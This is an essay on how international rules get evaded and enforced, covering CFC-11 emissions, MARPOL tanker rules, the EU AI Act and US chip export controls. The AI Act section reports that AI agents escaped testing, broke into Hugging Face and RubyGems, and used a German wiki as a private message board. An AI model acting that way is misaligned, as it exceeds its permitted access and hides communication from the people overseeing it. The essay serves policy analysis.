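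New production was one possible explanation. Another was a change in the winds that carry air up to the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, which could have slowed its removal. More detailed simulations suggested that such changes had exaggerated the rise by as much as half. They could not account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, as one would expect from a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

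Demolition also releases CFC-11 from old foam, but an increase from this source should have appeared first in the rich countries that installed most of the foam in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. If the production reports were accurate, old foam would have had to start leaking twice as fast within 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. An outside scientist told the Associated Press (2018) it was "rogue production".

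### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations can show that a new source exists, but by the time the gas reaches them it has mixed with air from elsewhere. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The instruments there recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew over them, and these spikes grew larger after 2012. The researchers fed weather data into computer models to work out where the plumes came from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

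Researchers found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of a banned ozone-destroying chemical in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. Eastern China's increase accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). Nobody has found the source of the rest. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia did not detect it, but large areas of the world have no station nearby. An article in The Conversation (2019) calls for a wider network so that scientists can identify violations sooner.

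Air samples also can't show who is using a gas or why. In the summer of 2018, weeks after the first study, reporters from the New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers. Several said openly that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The campaign group gathered such statements from 18 companies in ten provinces.

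China's government disputed the scale of the illegal production but sent inspectors to more than a thousand foam makers. They found illegal use at only a handful, far too little to account for thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The authorities closed some illegal factories and tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Small businesses were apparently evading their own government as well as the treaty. Beijing gave up little by stopping them, whereas Syria's government would have had to give up weapons it wanted to use.

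The extra CFC-11 emissions stopped fairly quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below the average for 2008 to 2012. Global emissions were also back to about their earlier level that year. Publicity may not be the only reason. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and another related gas fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was declining during 2017 and 2018, so some of the factories may have closed before anyone publicly accused China.

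The rise in CFC-11 emissions was not published until more than five years after it began. Tracing much of it to a region took another year, and emissions were back to normal between six and seven years after the rise began. The violations may have started earlier, because scientists had expected the decline in CFC-11 to speed up after 2002, as old foam ran out of the gas, and it never did.

Even so, the extra 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 4% of the roughly 350,000 tonnes the world emitted each year in the late 1980s, and the concentration in the air kept falling throughout. Some of the illegal gas is still inside foam in Chinese buildings and will escape over the coming decades.

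A newer discrepancy involves HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a common refrigerant. It does no significant harm to ozone, but a 2016 amendment extended the Protocol to gases of this kind. China and India make most of the refrigerant, and the measures they reported should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead, measurements showed that emissions reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Either the factories destroyed less of the gas than they claimed, or someone was making refrigerant without reporting it. The discrepancy showed that the official figures were badly wrong, but it wasn't yet a breach, because the duty to destroy HFC-23 began only in 2020.

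### Two rules for oil tankers

An empty tanker needs water in its tanks to stay stable. Until the 1950s, crews that had delivered their oil filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater, washed out the others, and dumped the oily mixture before they reached the next port. About 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, which on an average ship came to 400 tons a voyage. Tankers were putting a million tons or more of oil into the sea each year, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995).

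A 1954 treaty banned ships from discharging oil near coasts but left prosecution to the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. Szepes explains in *MARPOL 73/78* that flag states were reluctant to prosecute and coastal states had little ability to monitor ships. Owners could also choose a flag of convenience, which meant registering in a country that offered low taxes and asked few questions, without moving their operations there. Dempsey (1984), in *Compliance and Enforcement in International Law*, counts flags of convenience among the main reasons the treaty was hard to enforce.

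The next treaty, MARPOL, took effect in 1983 and limits discharges as well as regulating equipment. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may discharge only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total on any one voyage with ballast water must not exceed 1/15,000 of what the ship can carry.

Under the last limit, a tanker that carries 100,000 tons could discharge less than 7 tons of oil, compared with the 400 tons that used to go overboard. If every captain had obeyed, tankers would have almost stopped polluting.

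But patrol aircraft can't easily see a slick at night or prove which ship left it. Even when they can, a case about the 60-litre limit goes to the flag state. The total limit looks easier to enforce, because a tanker that arrives to load with completely clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its washings. But the inspectors who could check the tanks worked in oil-exporting countries. Those countries had little reason to look, since inspections delayed their customers and the oil washed up on other countries' beaches.

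MARPOL's equipment rules address the same oil by requiring certain systems on tankers. Segregated ballast tanks hold only water, so ballast never touches the cargo. Crude oil washing uses the cargo to clean the tanks, which leaves much less oil behind. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and newer ones needed both.

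In purely economic terms, requiring separate tanks was worse than limiting discharges. Separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. The opponents gave way largely because the United States was demanding double hulls, which would have cost even more. According to Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), the stronger treaty came about because the United States took over the leading role from Britain, wanted more protection, and had more power to insist on it.

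### Why owners kept the expensive rule

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares how well tankers complied with the discharge limits and with the equipment rules. The oil companies' own surveys in the 1970s suggested that many tankers, especially independent ones, were discharging far more than the limit then being introduced. But by 1991, 94% of tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the two systems, and 98% of newer ones had all the equipment the rules required.

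This comparison avoids much of the selection problem that von Stein found at the IMF. The same countries had accepted both sets of rules in the same period, and shipowners could save money by breaking either, so the members' being more willing to comply can't easily explain why they followed one set and not the other. Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

The calculation with p, G and L from the argument about evasion shows how much a rule's design can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew saves $10,000 by dumping oil at night, that the chance of someone seeing the slick and linking it to the ship is 1 in 20, and that the chance of the flag state then prosecuting is 1 in 5. The chance of punishment is then 1 in 100, so a penalty would have to exceed 99 times the gain, or $990,000, to deter the crew. Courts seldom imposed a penalty near that size for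 an ordinary discharge.

An owner who wants to leave out a required ballast tank, by contrast, has to ask a shipyard to build an illegal ship, a certifying company to approve it and an insurer to cover it, each of which would be risking its own business. Even if they all agree, any port inspector can find the violation at any time in the ship's life. MARPOL allows the port state to detain the ship without the flag state's cooperation, and a detained tanker loses money every day. Few owners would spend tens of millions of dollars on a ship that might be unable to trade. Builders and certifiers therefore prevented most violations before a ship sailed, and governments could rely on checks that the industry already carried out.

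Equipment rules work less well when they depend on the crew to operate the equipment honestly. Ships also produce oily waste in their engine rooms, and they must pass it through a separator and a meter before discharging the water. In May 2022 an American court fined the manager and owner of the tanker Evridiki a total of 3.1 million dollars for pollution offences and falsified records, according to Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*. During an inspection, the chief engineer had tried to falsify the meter's reading by feeding it clean water. That trick would not work with segregated ballast, because separate pipes and tanks keep the oil and water apart whatever the crew does.

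Total pollution from ships has fallen too. Szepes compares an estimate of 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s with one of 450,000 tons in 2007, and credits MARPOL with the decline. The two figures come from different sources and include accidents as well as deliberate discharges, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline came from the ballast tanks. Still, world trade grew a great deal in those years, and more oil would probably have ended up in the sea if ships had operated as before.

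### What a rule on AI could borrow

A limit on how many chips one site may hold would resemble the rule on ballast tanks, because chips and large data centres are visible, and suppliers, builders and power companies would all know about a breach before the site opened. A duty to test models carefully, or not to train them for certain purposes, is more like a discharge limit, because the developer has to obey it every day with no outsider watching. A cap on training compute falls between the two. Counting chips isn't enough to enforce it, so inspectors would need a meter, and a developer might falsify its readings, as the Evridiki's engineer tried to.

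Separate tanks keep oil out of ballast water permanently, but governments would have to keep lowering a limit on AI hardware as training methods improve. If every government had to ratify each change, the limit would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol's system, in which the parties can adjust existing schedules by majority vote, would suit AI better. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on this, but they might accept a rule that requires both their votes.

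Detection is the least encouraging part of the ozone case for frontier AI. CFC-11 spreads around the world, so scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could find it without China's permission, but a training run leaves no such trace.

Detection took more than five years, even though the gas can be measured in the atmosphere. The delay did limited harm because the ozone layer thins gradually and can recover. Enforcers of a rule against superintelligence might have only months to detect a violation.

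The ozone agreement was also unusually cheap to carry out. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money by selling the replacements. American officials calculated in the 1980s that avoiding skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the cost of the phase-out, even if other countries did little. A government in that position need not fear that acting first will put it at a disadvantage. But when the legal substitutes cost more, as they did for foam makers in Shandong, some businesses went back to the banned gas.

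Today's AI models may be an adequate substitute for more powerful ones in much ordinary business. But a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals has no substitute for frontier AI, and no plausible fund could pay it enough to give up that ambition. The trade ban and the fund are more promising for the many countries that don't build frontier systems but might host someone else's data centre. These countries depend on imported chips, so an agreement could offer a secure supply to those that join and withhold it from those that don't.

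## The European Union's AI Act: a supranational rule in force

The AI Act puts pressure on companies much as the Montreal Protocol put pressure on governments, by restricting market access for those outside the rules. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, but it then gives up about 450 million potential customers.

The rules for general-purpose models bind any provider that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge, whether the company is in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the documents and deal with the authorities. Unlike the treaties on weapons and pollution, these rules do not require the consent of the company's own government.

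Since August 2025 every provider has had to document its models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The deadline is August 2027 for models that were already on sale by then. Providers have heavier duties for models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could do large-scale harm.

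### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

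The developer must then test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

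These duties are vague, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires a developer to decide in advance which risks it will not accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model before release. It also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

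Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Although Meta refused to sign, it has the same legal duties as the companies that did, and it has to show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more questions.

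### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

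Under the deterrence formula, p > G/(G + L), a fine of €600 million deters the company from skipping tests to save €200 million only if the chance of paying exceeds 25%. If releasing a model early is worth €5 billion, the chance has to exceed 89%. Losing the European market could cost a large developer far more than the fine, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. In some requests, the Commission asked leading developers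 about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

By 9 October the AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models had carried out during tests, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent both companies more detailed questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that this was because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had reported incidents. She added that developers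 sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fine under the rules for general-purpose models, no finding of a breach and no restriction on any model.

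Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, so it is willing to punish large American companies. But it had opened that investigation more than two years earlier, in March 2024. If a case under the AI Act took as long, the model would probably be obsolete before the decision. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points to a related weakness. A developer facing a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

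The Commission is also preparing to rely less on what the companies tell it. It is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has a panel of 60 scientific experts and a channel for whistleblowers, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

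### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe or released them there late. In 2024 Meta released models that could interpret images, but their licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Apple released its AI features for the iPhone in the EU about five months after the American launch. But Meta's main dispute at the time concerned data protection, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't yet apply, so these cases show that companies will withhold or delay products because of European law in general.

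The clearest interruption to Europeans' access to frontier models in 2026 came from the US government order that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, as White reports for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Europeans may therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the AI Act.

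Withholding a model from the EU market is legal, and it partly serves the Act's purpose, because Europeans don't use a model that its developer hasn't shown to be safe. It fails to serve that purpose only where the danger can cross borders without a sale, such as when an agent breaks into someone else's servers.

### Who counts as the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model might also dispute that it is the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company could use just under 10^25 FLOP to modify it without taking on new duties, even though that much training might add dangerous abilities.

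The guidelines also cover developers whose licences exclude the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the provider. The rule formally closes a loophole, but it gives the duty to test the model to a company that didn't train it and may not know how it works.

There is no public evidence yet that a frontier developer has used either of these weaknesses in the Act's text to escape it.

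### Capable models below the threshold

The compute threshold has already missed a very capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published its size and the amount of text it was trained on. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took

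6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models that had probably used far more. DeepSeek wanted to save money and had limited access to chips, and nothing suggests it was trying to stay below a European limit. A company that did want to could use the same methods.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper, developers of ordinary models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and have to carry out tests designed for frontier models. The Commission can change the number without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This is better than a fixed figure, and it resembles the way the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their schedules. This power and the power to designate smaller models make the threshold tolerable as a first filter.

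Developers still supply the figures themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter in which several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check both compute and test results. No developer is known to have understated its compute to avoid the Act, but nobody outside the companies can easily find out, whereas inspectors could examine the meter on the tanker Evridiki.

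### Models used only inside the company

The law is least clear on models that a developer hasn't released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, a model reserved for internal research played the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties nevertheless apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. In October a Commission official took a narrower view, saying that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

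These positions are hard to reconcile. Under the official's version, a developer's duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the model had escaped. The broader reading is more convincing for a model that the company later sells than for a research model that no customer will ever use, because the company has to assess a model's risks before releasing it.

Andrš argues that even such a model may fall under the Act. The preamble offers some support, since under it a model can count as placed on the market when the developer uses it in its own system. There is an exception for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. But a model that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model could well be essential to that product. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have reached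 no clear consensus, and the EU's highest court may have to settle the matter.

This is the most important gap for evasion. A developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house and sell Europeans a weaker one, without moving anything abroad or lying to anyone. Developers already use unreleased models in their research for ordinary commercial reasons, and there is no evidence that they do so to avoid EU law.

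### Incidents that Brussels heard about late

The record on incident reports is mixed. Commission officials said in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the attacks before disclosing them publicly that month (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers, and OpenAI filed no formal report on the incident. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report, and adds that the Act is unclear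 about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

From May to July, agents also used a German wiki as their private message board. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI did report this case, but the Commission wouldn't disclose when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Code's deadlines don't clearly apply either, because they cover security breaches and serious harm, and agents' notes on a wiki don't obviously count as one or the other.

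OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident is documented, but whether it broke the law is still open. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing a list of examples.

The delay matters even if OpenAI did nothing illegal. Almost six months passed between the RubyGems incident and the detailed questions of 6 November, and for part of that time the Commission had no power to enforce an answer. A faster incident could be over long before the AI Office asked about it.

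### Refusal and political pressure

Open refusal would be risky, because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading answers. Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests. The letters to more than 30 companies without a data summary suggest that informal approaches were easier to ignore.

Companies have gained more by lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gave them part of what they wanted. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028.

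The Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act, but enforcement for general-purpose models, the part that matters most for frontier AI, began on schedule. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Pressure from Washington continues. After the EU fined Google, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". There is no direct evidence that such threats caused the Commission's slow start. Virkkunen says the Commission always begins with requests for information.

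### One model for the world, paperwork for Europe

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to make all its products to the strictest large market's rules than to make a separate version for that market. Other governments may also copy the rules.

Frontier models suit the first mechanism in one respect. Training is so expensive that a developer normally builds one model for the whole world, so if it fixes a dangerous flaw for the AI Office, users in Brazil benefit too. Documents, complaint procedures and access are much easier to limit to Europe. For example, OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a web form for requesting the model documentation the Act requires and making complaints under the Code's copyright chapter.

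It is harder to show that the Act changed how developers test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies on dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and the Code's safety chapter resembles those policies. The companies that signed the Code were partly promising to do what they already did, like the states that von Stein studied at the IMF.

Incident reports offer better evidence of an effect, at least within Europe. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, though the AI Act may have, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's report went to the Commission, and people elsewhere learned of the incident from the independent researchers. OpenAI has since promised a general framework for disclosing such events and says it is working with dozens of regulators around the world (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure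 framework within weeks*). The EU may have contributed to that promise, but bad publicity could explain it just as well.

The evidence therefore supports a modest Brussels effect. The Act has produced paperwork and some reports in Europe, and perhaps a little more caution worldwide.

### Cost and lost investment

Critics argue that the Act makes Europe a worse place to develop and use AI. Lawyers, documentation and outside tests cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than they cost Google. Investors dislike unclear rules and can put their money into American companies instead. If developers release products late in Europe, businesses that would have used them lose time. OpenAI asks for flexible and proportionate rules so that Europe can benefit from the technology. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that major developers want the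 industry to lead in setting safety standards.

The direct cost of compliance is probably small for frontier models. If a hypothetical company spends €300 million on training, €6 million of additional tests and paperwork raises its costs by 2%. A three-month delay could cost much more in lost sales, so the critics are right to worry about slow procedures.

However, the Act is a poor explanation for Europe's weakness in AI. Before the Commission proposed it in 2021, American companies already attracted several times as much private AI investment as European ones. The Act's strictest duties also fall mainly on American developers, though Mistral is the best-known exception. Many European businesses buy models instead of building them, and they suffer the damage if those models are unsafe. After the attack on Hugging Face, an association of small digital companies complained that Europe had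 responded with "silence".

The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a developer can't plan properly if the Commission gives different answers about whether the Act covers testing. Clearer guidance would lower the cost of compliance and make evasion harder, so critics and supporters should both want it.

### A dangerous model never sold in Europe

If an American or Chinese developer builds a dangerous model and uses it only at home, the Commission can't withdraw the model from the European market, because it was never offered there. The Act doesn't apply at all to models that are only for military purposes.

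If the model attacked European computers, the Commission could argue, as its official did in October, that the Act had become applicable. Member states could also investigate under their hacking laws. But those laws generally require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if an agent broke in without instructions. Either way, European authorities would act after the damage, against people and servers in another country.

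The Commission would have more influence over a developer that sold other models in Europe. It could ask about the unreleased model and threaten to scrutinize the others more closely, but it could impose a fine only for a breach involving a model that the Act covers. A developer with no European business would have little reason to reply.

Prevention would then depend on other governments or on hardware. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has signed a call for an international institution. Such an institution would need the support of the countries where frontier developers work. Europe's strongest hold over a foreign developer may come through ASML, a Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts where ASML may sell them, under export law separate from the AI Act.

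## Export controls on AI chips: smuggling and its effect

Governments can control AI chips because few companies can make them. According to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, from WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, Nvidia had about 92% of the 2025 market for separate graphics processors, the kind of chip used for most AI work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML's machines. A rival would need years and tens of billions of dollars to replace any of these three companies.

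US controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad needs an American licence if its maker relied on certain American technology or equipment, as every leading chip factory does. The controls are national law, applied abroad without other countries' agreement. They are also the largest real-world test so far of how people evade a rule on AI's main physical input.

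### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The chip rule applied only to processors that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly, so the rule did not cover them. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for those chips too, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for China. BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

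Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS published in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing held back most of the deliveries because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. In November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were banned throughout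 (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

Controls on chipmaking equipment need allies' cooperation, because otherwise Dutch and Japanese firms could sell China equipment that American firms may not. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan began requiring licences for some older types. China still buys less advanced machines, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue from sales there. Taiwan put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, on its own control list in 2025 and has begun prosecuting smugglers.

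### Counting what smugglers hide

In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had described large operations by early 2024. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many chips have been smuggled, although nobody can count them directly.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed attempt to estimate AI chip smuggling to China, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers claimed to have roughly 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips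 smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, made a later and broader estimate of chip smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026), using two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. It then lowers the total for allegations that may be false or shipments that may not have arrived, and raises it for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

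The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is a million at a detection rate of 10% but 125,000 at 80%. The count of known smuggled chips is also uncertain, because two cases that no court has decided account for nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents.

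Other records confirm that smuggling happens but provide less evidence of its scale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These numbers are small, but they include only chips named in documents. Customs statistics suggest far more smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't show which servers contained banned chips.

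### Arrests two years later

In March 2026, in the biggest prosecution so far, the US charged people connected with the American manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the sale of $2.5 billion of its servers to a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China and implies that the total was higher. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

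In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)). In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in 2025, and its plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

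Enforcement has spread beyond the United States. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in June (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)). The Singaporean company Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is under criminal investigation in the United States but says it complies with export law.

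Under the deterrence formula, these cases probably don't deter smugglers enough. One broker in Epoch AI's data bought 4,800 chips for about $180 million and resold them for $230 million. If he had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing $150 million to make the deal a bad bet. A prison sentence of up to 20 years might be that bad for someone in California, but a dealer in China has little to fear because selling the chips is legal there. Arrests also come late. Prosecutors say Lui shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024, so the chips had probably been running for years before police arrested him.

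### Legal ways to the same chips

Chinese companies have also obtained a lot of computing power without breaking any rule. Until 2023, their foreign subsidiaries in most countries could buy chips that were banned from export to China. BIS ended this by requiring a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. But a Malaysian or Japanese company could still buy the chips and rent them out to Chinese customers over the internet, which was generally lawful.

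BIS restricted rentals on 19 November 2026, under a rule that BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and

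12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

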